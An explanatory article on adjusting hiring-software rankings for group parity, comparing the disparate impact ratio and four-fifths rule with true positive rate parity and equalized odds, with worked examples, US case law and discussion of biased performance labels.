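# Adjusting hiring rankings for group parity: true positive rate parity, the disparate impact ratio, and the law

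## How candidates are ranked, and what post-processing does to the ranking

Employers that receive more applications than their staff can read often use software to rank applicants. The software scores each applicant, sorts the applicants by score, and shows a recruiter the top of the list. Sometimes one group, such as women or applicants of one race, reaches the top less often than another. The employer can then adjust the scores or the list until the groups fare alike by some chosen measure. Computer scientists call this post-processing because it happens after the scoring model has run.

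Employers and researchers use several measures of group parity. The disparate impact ratio compares the share of each group's applicants whom the employer selects, and federal guidelines from 1978 set four-fifths as a rough threshold. True positive rate parity compares the share of each group's qualified applicants whom the employer selects. The choice of measure can change who gets an interview. Whether the employer may adjust the ranking at all depends mostly on discrimination law.

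### From application to shortlist

Suppose an insurance company advertises for a claims handler and 200 people apply, which is an ordinary number. Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, put the average at more than 100 candidates per posting. In *Co-designing for Compliance*, He, Baranowska and colleagues (2026) worked with the job platform InfoJobs on 1,778,532 applications to 8,429 job offers, about 211 per offer. Recruiters sometimes face tens of thousands of resumes, according to *AutoScreen-FW* (2026), a paper on screening resumes with language models.

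The software turns each application into data such as schools, job titles, years of experience and skills, and a model computes a score from the data. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, by Scherer, King and Mrkonich, gives a simple example of how such a model is built. An employer records the education and years of experience that 100 current employees had when they were hired, along with their latest performance ratings. A statistical procedure finds the formula that best predicts the rating from education and experience, and the employer uses it to score new applicants. In this example, the rating is the label, the recorded outcome that stands for "qualified".

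Labels differ from one system to another. Among the datasets that Fabris and colleagues survey, one records whether a company interviewed the applicant and made an offer, and another records whether the applicant got a callback. A model trained on callbacks predicts recruiters' decisions, not who would have done the job well. Performance ratings can also be biased, because stereotypes about competence can lower supervisors' ratings of women and Black employees.

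The company now sorts its 200 applicants by score and chooses whom to invite. It may set a cut-off and invite everybody who scores 70 or more, so the number of invitations depends on how well the applicants score. Or it may have staff for only 50 telephone interviews and invite the 50 applicants with the highest scores, which engineers call a top-k shortlist (here k is 50). Under a top-k rule, adding one applicant to the shortlist means removing another.

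A person usually makes the choice after the ranking. In the simplified process that He and colleagues describe, the system scores each applicant from their features and ranks them by score, and a human evaluator decides after seeing both the score and the rank. The ranking still affects the decision. If a results page holds 25 names, the 26th candidate is at a disadvantage however small the gap in score, and Fabris and colleagues warn that recruiters may also rely too much on the software.

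Some rankings are made before anyone applies. LinkedIn Recruiter, a search tool for recruiters, retrieves the members who match a search from a pool of hundreds of millions, then orders them with several models in turn. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) explain in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* that the scores are meant to estimate the likelihood of a successful hire.

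### What employers use today

The share of employers that rank applicants this way is uncertain. SHRM, a professional association for human resources staff, surveyed 1,908 HR professionals in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 27% of their organisations used AI in recruiting, with resume parsing and candidate-job matching among the uses. The figures were higher in a poll of 1,000 hiring managers by Resume Genius, a resume company. CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 79% said their companies used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% said they used it to screen or rank applications.

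The same article describes AI as mostly a help with administrative and early-stage tasks. Yet WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026) reports another survey in which 65% of hiring managers said that AI rejected applicants before any human reviewed them. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but part of the difference may arise because some respondents count simple screening questions, such as whether the applicant holds a driving licence, as AI and others don't.

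Workday, a leading supplier of HR software, faces a lawsuit over AI tools that allegedly discriminate against older, minority and disabled applicants, according to The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* (2026). LinkedIn sells an agent, Hiring Assistant, that turns a job description and a hiring manager's notes into a set of qualifications and builds a pipeline of matching candidates, according to SHRM's *LinkedIn Debuts AI Agent to Streamline Recruiting Tasks*.

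Large language models (LLMs) have made it possible to rank candidates without data on past employees, because an LLM can take a resume and a job description as plain text and return a judgment. Recruiters use them both for single decisions and at scale, according to *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026). An LLM ranking may involve no label, so an employer that wants to know how its qualified applicants fared must define "qualified" some other way.

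The form of the judgment matters too. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four LLMs on 210 artificial resumes for 14 jobs, using six forms of judgment: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score from 0 to 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two resumes, and a ranking of four. Removing three required qualifications from a resume or adding three preferred ones changed the 0–100 score more reliably than the grade or the shortlist-or-reject verdict. When choosing between two resumes, all four models picked the stronger one more often when it came second.

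If the LLM gives only a yes or no for each candidate, post-processing has no order to adjust. If the LLM ranks candidates by comparing them, the employer is adjusting a ranking already affected by accidents of presentation. Scores are the easiest to adjust, but the same score means different things in different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the score cut-off that best matched each model's own shortlist decisions, and it ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for two others. An employer that changes its LLM but keeps its cut-off may therefore get a quite different shortlist.

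### The rates that describe a shortlist

Suppose the 200 applicants for the claims job are split evenly between group A and group B, which might be men and women. The company shortlists 30 people from group A and 20 from group B. If it knew which applicants were qualified, it could sort group A into four cells, according to whether each person was qualified and whether they were shortlisted.

| Group A | Qualified | Not qualified | Total |
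|---|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Not shortlisted | 16 | 54 | 70 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Every rate needed for comparing groups comes from these cells:

- Base rate: the share of the group's applicants who carry the label "qualified", 40 out of 100, or 40%.
- Selection rate: the share of the group's applicants whom the company shortlists, 30 out of 100, or 30%.
- True positive rate (TPR): the share of the group's qualified applicants whom the company shortlists, 24 out of 40, or 60%.
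- False positive rate: the share of the group's unqualified applicants whom the company shortlists, 6 out of 60, or 10%.
- Precision: the share of the group's shortlisted applicants who are qualified, 24 out of 30, or 80%.

TPR and precision have the same numerator, the 24 qualified people on the shortlist, and are easy to confuse. TPR is the share of qualified people who were shortlisted, which is what a qualified applicant cares about. Precision is the share of the shortlist that is qualified, which matters more to the manager who will spend a week on interviews.

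The selection rate is the only one of the five measures that the company can compute on the day it draws up the shortlist. The other four depend on the label, a performance rating that arrives months later and only for the people the company hired. The 16 qualified applicants it passed over will never have one. Developers get around this by running the model on past cases with known outcomes or by using a stand-in for the label. He et al. report that staff on a large platform cannot label candidates by hand for every job offer, so the platform must use the matching algorithm's own scores to estimate who is qualified, which risks building bias into the definition of "qualified".

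### Changing the data, the training or the output

An employer or vendor that finds a gap between groups can intervene before, during or after model training. Pre-processing changes the data, for example by removing gendered words such as "waitress" from resumes, or by resampling the training set so that each group has an equal share of the good and bad outcomes. In-processing changes the training. In a common version, a second network is trained to predict an applicant's sex or race from the main model's internal representation of the resume, and training penalises the main model whenever the prediction is correct. Fabris and colleagues find that methods for hiding traces of group membership are very popular in hiring research. These methods can shrink large gaps between groups, but the improvement is unconvincing where the gap is already small.

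Post-processing changes the model's output without changing the data or the model. For the claims job, the company could replace the five lowest-scoring group A applicants on the shortlist with the five highest-scoring group B applicants who missed it. Each group would then have 25 people on the list and a selection rate of 25%. The company could get the same list by adding a fixed number of points to every group B score or by setting a lower cut-off for group B, provided the order within each group stays the same.

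LinkedIn chose post-processing for Recruiter, and Geyik and colleagues, who built the system, give practical reasons. A re-ranking step works with any model, so engineers need not redo it each time the model changes. It can also run last, which matters because recruiting products often apply business rules after scoring, such as removing candidates who already work at the recruiter's company, and these rules may undo an earlier correction. Engineers can also build the step as a separate component and add it to an existing system with little disruption. Geyik and colleagues add that removing bias from the data or the training proved harder, because other features of a profile contain information about the protected trait. An employer that rents an LLM from a vendor has a further reason to re-rank, since it usually cannot retrain the model but can always reorder the results.

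Re-ranking also lets the employer set a target and meet it. Changing the data or the training may close the gap on the developer's test set, but, as Fabris and colleagues point out, there is no guarantee that the gap will stay closed for the people who apply after deployment. Re-ranking works on the actual applicants. The company can match selection rates exactly, up to rounding, because it can count both groups on the list. It can also equalise true positive rates on past data, or for whatever stand-in it uses for "qualified", but the actual rates will match only to the extent that the stand-in is right and new applicants resemble past ones.

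### Knowing each applicant's group

Post-processing typically requires the employer to know each applicant's group when ranking them. Most pre-processing and in-processing methods need this information only for the training data, if at all. An employer can ask applicants for their group, but they may decline to answer or suspect that the answer will count against them.

The employer can also use a second model to estimate how likely each applicant is to belong to the disadvantaged group. In a method that Fabris and colleagues describe, the employer adds this estimate to the job score, then replaces the shortlisted applicants who have the lowest sums with the unselected applicants who have the highest. Resumes contain many clues to group membership, such as names and languages. But if the estimate is wrong, an applicant can lose a place, or someone the adjustment wasn't meant to help can gain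 one.

In the European Union, employers have difficulty even asking for this data. The General Data Protection Regulation prohibits, by default, the processing of data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, and employers can seldom rely on applicants' consent because applicants may fear the consequences of refusing. A method designed by He and colleagues allows monitoring despite these limits. An independent third party asks applicants for the data after they have learned their results, and splits each answer into two coded halves, one for itself and one for the hiring company. The two can then compute group statistics together without either seeing any individual's answer. They can measure a gap between groups this way, but they can't close it by re-ranking, because neither party can look up which group an applicant belongs to.

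### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Post-processing remains less popular than methods that hide group membership from the model, probably in part because it needs group data. Fabris and colleagues also suggest a legal reason. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on workplace discrimination, allows two kinds of claim, which Scherer and colleagues describe in detail.

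Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For example, an employer commits disparate treatment if it rejects an applicant because she is a woman. Most cases concern intentional acts. Employers rarely admit their reasons, so plaintiffs usually have to prove intent from the circumstances.

Under disparate impact law, an employer may be liable for a test or requirement that mentions no group but screens out one group much more than another, unless it can show that the requirement relates to the job. The Supreme Court first recognised such claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where a company's requirement of a high school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test had excluded a disproportionate number of Black workers.

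With 30 people from group A and 20 from group B on the claims-handler shortlist, the ratio of selection rates is two-thirds, and the company has reason to fear a disparate impact claim from group B. If it replaces five people from group A with five from group B, the five who lost their interviews can claim disparate treatment, arguing that they lost them because of their race or sex. A separate clause of Title VII also forbids altering the results of employment tests on those grounds. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court called the presence of both theories in Title VII a "statutory conflict".

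## The disparate impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The disparate impact ratio is the selection rate of the group that fares worse divided by the selection rate of the group that fares better. On the claims-handler shortlist, the company chose 20 of 100 applicants from group B and 30 of 100 from group A:

Disparate impact ratio = lower selection rate ÷ higher selection rate = 0.20 ÷ 0.30 = 0.67

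A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0 means that the employer selected nobody from one of the groups. With more than two groups, the employer divides each group's rate by the highest rate. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is the federal agency that enforces Title VII. In the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*, a set of questions and answers, an imaginary employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. The last three groups' ratios to the white rate are 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact, so there is evidence of it only against American Indian applicants.

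The result depends on how the employer draws the groups. The official answers call for comparisons between men and women and between races, but not between subgroups such as Black women and white women. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 white women, 50 of 100 Black men, 30 of 100 Black women and 30 of 100 white men. Men, women, Black applicants and white applicants are all selected at a rate of 40%, yet Black women are selected at only three-fifths the rate of white women. In 2023 the EEOC took a wider view in *Select Issues*, its guidance on hiring software, which gave Asian women as an example of a group that a tool could unlawfully exclude.

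### Where four-fifths comes from

After Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964, employers were unsure which tests they could lawfully give applicants, and federal agencies gave them differing guidelines. Raghavan and Kim tell the history in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024). In 1978 the EEOC, the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor agreed on a single text, the Uniform Guidelines. The Guidelines require employers to justify any selection procedure that has an adverse impact, normally with a validity study showing that the procedure predicts or reflects job performance. Such studies are complex and expensive, and a procedure with no adverse impact doesn't need one, so the definition of adverse impact mattered a great deal to employers.

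Section 4D (EEOC, 1978) generally treats a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and a rate above four-fifths as no such evidence. The agencies preferred a ratio to a test of statistical significance because many employers hire only a few people at a time. With small numbers, even a large, real difference between groups will often not be statistically significant.

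Section 4D also has exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap may still be adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. For example, an employer known for turning women away may attract only a few, very strong female applicants, so its selection rates will look fair. A larger gap may not be adverse impact if the numbers are small and the gap is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made the applicant pool unusual. For example, advertising widely to one group may attract many more applicants from it, including weaker ones, which lowers that group's selection rate.

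In the questions and answers, the agencies wrote that the rule "is not intended as a legal definition" and described it as a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies. They gave an example that passes the rule but still counts as adverse impact. An employer rejects everybody with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, a ratio of 0.94, but Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. The Labor Department's copy of the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978) was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026, though there were moves against the Guidelines that year.

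### A rule of thumb in court

Writers on hiring software still often mistake the four-fifths rule for the law. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) calls it the "dominant legal test for adverse impact" in the United States. Some software vendors also cite it as a measure of legal compliance, according to Raghavan and Kim.

Courts have given the four-fifths rule much less weight. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), Justice O'Connor wrote that the rule "has not provided more than a rule of thumb for the courts". She also declined to name any other decisive number, and approved of judging disparities case by case. Only four justices joined this part of the opinion. Three others disputed much of what she wrote about burdens of proof, but did not dispute her account of how a plaintiff shows that a disparity is significant.

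Raghavan and Kim collect later federal appeals court rulings on the four-fifths rule. The Ninth Circuit called the rule not legally binding in 1985, and the Third Circuit wrote in 2010 that it "has not been particularly persuasive". Some plaintiffs with a ratio below 0.8 have established adverse impact, but others have failed because their samples were too small. Employers with ratios above 0.8 have also had to defend their tests. Raghavan and Kim conclude that a court can find disparate impact when the ratio is above 0.8 and can reject the claim when it is below.

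A court can find disparate impact even when the ratio is well above four-fifths, as the First Circuit did in *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014). Boston's police department tested its officers' hair for drugs every year. Between 1999 and 2006, 55 of 4,222 tests on Black officers and cadets were positive for cocaine, against 30 of 10,885 tests on white ones. The pass rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, which gives a ratio of 0.99. The trial court accepted the department's argument that a gap of this size could not be disparate impact. The First Circuit reversed because the gap was almost certainly not due to chance, and the four-fifths rule, as a rule of thumb, could not outweigh that evidence. The department could still try to prove that the test was a business necessity.

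### Statistical significance

Courts mostly ask whether the gap between the groups' selection rates could be due to luck. A statistician assumes that the employer's practice gives members of both groups the same chance of selection, then calculates the probability that luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the real one. This probability is the p-value. If it is below 5%, statisticians usually call the gap statistically significant. Most federal courts use this threshold, which can also be expressed as 1.96 standard deviations from equal rates.

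Several tests will do the calculation, including Fisher's exact test and the chi-squared test. One of the simplest is the z-test, which gives the distance in standard deviations:

z = (rate A − rate B) ÷ √[p × (1 − p) × (1/a + 1/b)]

Here p is the selection rate for all applicants combined, and a and b are the numbers of applicants in the two groups. For the claims job, p is 0.25 and z is 0.10 ÷ 0.061, or 1.63. The p-value is about 10%, so the gap in selection rates is not significant at the 5% level, even though the company fails the four-fifths rule.

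Raghavan and Kim compare two firms that each hire 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has 10 of each. The ratio is 0.67 at both, but at the small firm z is only 0.52. The small firm hired three men and two women. Five jobs cannot be split evenly, so it would have failed the four-fifths rule whomever it hired. If it had hired two men and three women, the adverse impact would have been against men. At the same rates, the gap would be statistically significant with about 145 applicants per group.

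In large samples, even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. The First Circuit gave the example of a coin that lands on tails in 50.1% of a million flips, an excess of one flip in a thousand. On a platform with more than a million applications, such as InfoJobs, a gap too small to matter could be statistically significant. Some courts therefore also ask whether the gap is practically significant, and in a 1991 case the Second Circuit found no disparate impact because the gap was too small. The First Circuit refused to add this requirement because there is no agreed way to measure practical significance and the parties could not predict the result.

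### Where the ratio misleads

A selective employer can fail the four-fifths rule with a much smaller gap in hiring rates than a less selective employer that passes. Raghavan and Kim compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first has a ratio of 0.75 and fails, while the second has a ratio of 0.81 and passes. If each hired Black applicants at the white rate, the first would hire five more of every 1,000 Black applicants, and the second 170 more. An employer that hires more than 80% of every group cannot fail the rule.

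The First Circuit made the same point with an imaginary police department that has 500 Black and 1,200 white officers. If the department fires 90 Black officers and no white ones, it passes the four-fifths rule, because 82% of the Black officers keep their jobs, against 100% of the white officers. If it gives a raise to 12 white officers and 3 Black ones, it fails. The rule leaves open whether to compare the rates at which officers keep their jobs or the rates at which they lose them. Comparing the rates of job loss would flag the 90 firings, but it would also flag a department that fired a single Black officer and nobody else.

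A ranking has as many ratios as it has possible cut-offs. Suppose the company ranks the 200 applicants for the claims job once and considers shortlists of different lengths:

| Length of shortlist | From group A | From group B | Disparate impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 6 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 55 | 45 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |

The company can pass the four-fifths rule by inviting 100 people instead of 50, without changing the ranking. If it then interviews in rank order until it fills the job, group B is no better off than before.

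In 2000 the Memphis police department gave 120 sergeants a written test for promotion to lieutenant. With a pass mark of 70, the results violated the four-fifths rule. The consultant lowered the mark to 66 and gave everyone credit for nine faulty questions. After these changes, 51 of 57 white sergeants and 47 of 63 Black sergeants passed, a ratio of 0.83. The city argued that meeting the four-fifths rule settled the matter. In *Isabel v. City of Memphis* (2005), the Sixth Circuit upheld the finding of adverse impact anyway, because the difference in pass rates was still statistically significant. The order of the test scores also still affected the order of promotions.

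An employer can also achieve a high ratio while choosing badly from one group. Suppose the company ranks group A carefully, and 24 of the 30 people it shortlists are qualified, but it fills group B's 30 places at random. If 40 of group B's 100 applicants are qualified, it will shortlist about 12 of them. The ratio is 1, but about 28 qualified people from group B are passed over, and about 18 unqualified ones go to interviews they will probably fail. A similar problem can arise with a model trained mostly on data about group A. It may predict much less accurately for group B, and equal selection rates won't reveal this.

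### From a test to a target

Agencies and courts use selection rates to examine an employer's past decisions, while developers also use them to shape a model before anyone applies. According to Raghavan and Kim, a learning algorithm is usually set to find the most accurate model for the data, and the developer adds the condition that the disparate impact ratio must not fall below four-fifths. In commercial practice, developers often do this more manually. They compare selection rates, remove the data that contribute most to a gap, and rebuild the model, repeating these steps until it passes.

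An algorithm that sacrifices accuracy to meet a condition usually sacrifices no more than necessary, so a target of 0.8 tends to produce a ratio of about 0.8. If an employer selects 25% of one group and 20% of another, the ratio is exactly 0.8, but with about 540 applicants in each group the gap is statistically significant. A large employer could therefore meet the target and still give a plaintiff statistical evidence for a disparate impact claim.

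The developer also has to guess who will apply. Whether a model passes depends on the people it is tested on, so one that passes in New York may fail in Atlanta, or in New York a few years later. The choice of test data also leaves room for cheating. A developer can add well-qualified members of the disadvantaged group to the test set, or keep the set small so that no gap reaches statistical significance, and neither step helps real applicants. With a search tool such as LinkedIn Recruiter, where nobody has applied, the developer can choose whether the pool is every member of the site or only people in the right industry. An employer that re-ranks its actual applicants doesn't have to guess, but it can still choose badly among them.

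Raghavan and Kim's deeper worry is that a firm expecting courts to look at selection rates may build a model that passes and never ask why the groups scored differently. Justice O'Connor worried in *Watson* that employers would adopt quotas to keep their statistics safe and describe them in euphemisms. A developer can check more than selection rates because it usually has outcome labels for its past cases, which a court lacks for rejected applicants. Raghavan and Kim propose that audits also report how accurately the model predicts, whether it predicts equally well for each group, and whether the same score goes with the same outcomes in each group. They would not let a firm use a passing audit as a defense against later claims.

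### The case for the ratio

Raghavan and Kim would nonetheless keep comparisons of selection rates in every audit, partly because these comparisons need no labels, so they cover every applicant and biased labels can't distort them. Suppose a firm favoured men for years and trains a model on its past hiring decisions. The model may look accurate and fair when measured against those decisions, but its selection rates will still show that it picks few women.

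The ratio is also easy to audit, because an outsider needs only the number of applicants and the number selected in each group. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools that reports selection rates and impact ratios, as Barach notes. Comparing selection rates also answers the first question a court asks in a disparate impact case, before it considers whether the test is job-related. Defending a hiring practice beyond that point is expensive, so employers have good reason to know the answer in advance, which requires checking statistical significance as well as the ratio.

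Pressure to narrow the gap can also improve the model. Several models may predict almost equally well yet select the groups at quite different rates, and a developer who never compares those rates has no reason to look for the model with the smallest gap. The EEOC warned in its 2023 guidance that an employer could be liable if it considered a less discriminatory algorithm during development and failed to adopt it.

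## True positive rate parity

True positive rate parity means that every group has the same true positive rate (TPR), the share of its qualified applicants whom the employer selects:

Probability of selection, if qualified and in group A = probability of selection, if qualified and in group B

Suppose the company somehow learns which of the 200 applicants for the claims job were qualified:

| | Group A | Group B |
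|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified | 40 | 20 |
| Shortlisted | 30 | 20 |
| Qualified and shortlisted | 24 | 12 |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |

The shortlist meets TPR parity because 60% of the qualified applicants in each group got an interview, but its disparate impact ratio is 0.67. Real shortlists rarely have exactly equal TPRs, so researchers usually report the gap in percentage points.

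### One cut-off or all of them

A ranking can meet TPR parity at one shortlist length and miss it at another. Suppose 12 of the 14 group A applicants in the company's top 20 are qualified, as are 4 of the 6 from group B. The TPR is then 30% for group A and 20% for group B, so a recruiter who reads only the first 20 names sees a shortlist without parity, even if the top 50 has it.

A stricter version therefore requires parity at every cut-off, which means that qualified applicants in both groups must have the same distribution of scores. Fabris and colleagues describe a measure by Nandy and colleagues that is equal to the largest TPR gap across all cut-offs.

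For rankings, Rastogi and Joachims (2023), in *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty*, require parity in the top k places for every k. In place of labels, they use the model's estimate of each person's probability of being qualified. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of qualified people in a group. The condition is:

For every k: | expected share of A's qualified people in the top k − expected share of B's qualified people in the top k | ≤ δ

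The small allowance δ is necessary because a list consists of whole people, so a list with one name cannot give both groups an equal share.

Rastogi and Joachims show why the condition matters with an imaginary college that has 500 places and 12,000 applicants. A model estimates each applicant's chance of being qualified. It has plenty of data on the 10,000 majority applicants, and gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance and the rest 1%. It has little data on the 2,000 minority applicants and gives each of them 10%. The 1,000 majority applicants with a 90% chance, about 900 of whom are qualified, rank above every minority applicant. The college goes down this ranking and fills its places before anyone reads a minority application, although about 200 minority applicants are qualified.

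In a case like this, parity can greatly reduce the number of qualified people found. To include equal shares of each group's qualified applicants, the first 500 names would have to contain about 177 majority and 323 minority applicants, and the reviewers would find about 192 qualified people among them instead of 450. The method also assumes that the probabilities are accurate within each group and that human reviewers recognise qualified people without bias.

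### Equalized odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) defined two measures that people often confuse. "Equal opportunity" is true positive rate parity. "Equalized odds" also requires equal false positive rates, so that unqualified applicants have the same chance of selection in every group.

The claims shortlist happens to meet both TPR parity and equalized odds. It includes 6 of the 60 unqualified applicants in group A and 8 of the 80 in group B, a false positive rate of 10% in each group. If the company removed four of those eight people, group B's false positive rate would fall to 5%, and the shortlist would still meet TPR parity but not equalized odds.

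An employer can raise a group's TPR by inviting more of its applicants almost indiscriminately, because TPR doesn't count the unqualified people invited. Equalized odds closes this loophole but is harder to achieve. If a model predicts better for one group than for another, it must give up the extra accuracy in the better-predicted group. Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, proved that a rule without randomness can satisfy equalized odds only under restrictive conditions. The usual solution is a lottery for applicants with middling scores, which is hard to explain to an applicant who loses it. TPR parity normally needs only a suitable cut-off for each group.

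Hardt and colleagues compared fairness rules on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, counting people who did not default as qualified. A lender would earn 92.8% of the maximum profit under TPR parity, 80.2% under equalized odds, and 69.8% under equal approval rates. These figures come from lending, and hiring data are usually much poorer.

### From test fairness to machine learning

Psychologists had proposed TPR parity more than 40 years earlier. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, trace the idea to the debate over school and employment tests that followed the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

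Anne Cleary, a researcher on educational tests, proposed that a test is biased if its predictions are consistently too high or too low for one group. An employer that follows this definition selects the people with the highest predicted performance. In 1971 Robert Thorndike proposed that each group's selection rate should be proportional to its success rate. Under his proposal, if 50% of one group and 80% of another could do the job, the employer should select them at rates in the ratio 5 to 8.

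Thorndike's rule lets an employer select the right number of people from a group but choose the wrong ones. In *Bias in Selection* (1973), Nancy Cole proposed that people who could succeed should have the same probability of selection in every group, which is TPR parity. She called this the "equal opportunity model", and others called it the conditional probability model.

Cole worked out what each rule would do with 100 openings, 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants. In one of her cases the test predicts performance equally well for both groups, but 31% of the minority group and 50% of the majority group could succeed:

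| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary: highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Thorndike: in proportion to success rates | 13.3% | 21.6% |
| Cole: equal TPR | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Equal selection rates | 20% | 20% |

Cole was most concerned about tests that predict badly for one group. Under Cleary's rule, a weak test gives everyone in the group a prediction close to the group's average, so few or none reach the cut-off. In another of Cole's cases, the employer selects nobody from the minority group, though 15.9% of its members could succeed. Cole argued that the employer should bear the consequences of a poor test, because only the employer can look for a better one.

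Research on definitions of test fairness had largely stopped by the end of the 1970s. Darlington had already proved that Cleary's and Thorndike's rules conflict unless the test is perfect or performance is unrelated to group. In 2001 Cole wrote that the field had found no generally accepted way to decide whether a test is fair. Hardt and colleagues arrived at Cole's definition in 2016 without citing her, and gave much the same reason for it. They wanted to move the "burden of uncertainty" from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker, who can pay for better data.

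### The argument for parity

The argument for TPR parity has three premises:

1. Selection should depend on whether a person can do the job.
2. The label records who can do the job.
3. People who are equally qualified should have equal chances, whatever their group.

If all three are true, the employer should select the same share of people labelled "qualified" from each group.

Most employers would accept that selection should depend on ability, but TPR parity treats ability as a yes or a no, so an outstanding claims handler and a barely adequate one count the same. Cole acknowledged this and thought it reasonable when an institution rewards everyone who meets a minimum standard, for example with a degree or continued employment. TPR parity is less suitable when an employer wants the best five of 200 applicants.

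Focusing on ability also means accepting any existing difference in ability. If group B had worse schools, fewer of its members may be qualified, and TPR parity does nothing for those who are unqualified as a result. Statistics cannot settle whether employers should help repair such disadvantages, which would be a reason to prefer equal selection rates, or answer only for their own decisions, which would be a reason to prefer TPR parity.

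TPR parity gives qualified people in each group the same chance of being hired, but an employer sees only scores when it chooses, not who is qualified. In 1966 the psychologist Robert Guion defined unfair discrimination as giving people with equal probabilities of success unequal probabilities of being hired. If a score of 70 means the same probability of success in both groups, Guion's rule requires the same treatment for everyone who scores 70. TPR parity may require the employer to hire someone from group B with a 70 and reject someone from group A with the same score. Thorndike similarly concluded that his own group rule and fairness to individuals "will always be in conflict".

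Parity also compares only group averages, so the company could select 60% of group B's qualified applicants while overlooking nearly all of those who trained abroad.

A gap in TPR doesn't show that the model is discriminating. Hardt and colleagues constructed two situations with identical statistics. In one, the score uses a feature such as the language a person speaks at home, which reveals the group but has no effect of its own on the outcome. In the other, the score uses only income, which affects whether people repay a loan and happens to differ between groups. Only the first looks like profiling, but no test based on scores, groups and outcomes can tell them apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore recommend using their measures to find problems that need investigation, not to prove fairness or unfairness.

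### Who counts as qualified

True positive rate parity assumes that the label records who can do the job, which is its weakest assumption in hiring. Loan repayment is a recorded fact, but the measure of job performance is often a supervisor's opinion. Thorndike warned in 1971 that discussions of fairness had assumed a "perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased" measure of success. Hardt and colleagues tell users to examine how they define and collect the outcome.

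Because employers have outcomes only for the people they hired, their records can also hide a gap. Suppose that each group had 40 qualified applicants in the past, and that the company hired everybody who scored at least 60. It now wants to know the TPR at a cut-off of 70:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 40 | 40 |
| Scored 60 or more, so hired | 36 | 24 |
| Scored 70 or more | 24 | 16 |
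| TPR among past hires | 67% | 67% |
| TPR among all qualified applicants | 60% | 40% |

The company's records show perfect parity because they leave out the 16 qualified group B applicants it rejected. The company could identify them only by hiring some low scorers or getting evidence from elsewhere.

Personal relationships, like stereotypes, can bias performance ratings. Fabris and colleagues point out that managers may give higher ratings to employees they get along with, which can hurt groups with few members in management. Some employers use tenure as the label instead. But people who face harassment or discrimination at work may leave sooner, so a model that predicts tenure may penalise the groups that the employer treats worst.

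Suppose the company tests its ranking on 100 current employees from each group and gets the figures in the first table of this section, with a TPR of 60% in both groups. Suppose also that 30 of the employees in group B are qualified, but supervisors recorded only 20 of them as qualified.

The effect depends on whom the supervisors missed. If the ten missing people have the same spread of scores as the other qualified people in group B, the ranking will select about six of them. The true TPR is then 18 out of 30, still 60%. But a model trained on the supervisors' ratings is likely to give low scores to the kind of people supervisors overlook. If the ranking selects only two of the ten, the true TPR for group B is 14 out of 30, or 47%. The company's report still shows 60% for both groups and counts those two people as mistakes because they are labeled "unqualified".

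*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example from medicine. A hospital uses past health care costs to decide who needs a treatment, but some minority patients have had less access to care and so have lower costs. Even if the hospital enforces equalized odds, the minority patients it selects can be sicker than the majority patients. Akpinar and colleagues also built a simulation that adds known errors to training data and checks the results against the original, correct labels. An equalized odds correction worked when the data had too few examples from a group, but it needed a lot of data. It did not work well for the other errors they tried, including labels that are wrong more often for one group.

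Even with accurate ratings, the company has to choose which ratings count as qualified, and that choice affects TPR. Suppose supervisors rate employees from 1 to 5, and the company counts 4 and above as qualified, which gives the 40 and 20 in the first table. If it counts 3 and above, there might be 60 qualified people in group A and 50 in group B. The same shortlist might include 27 of the 60 and 15 of the 50. TPR would then be 45% for group A and 30% for group B, although the ranking hasn't changed.

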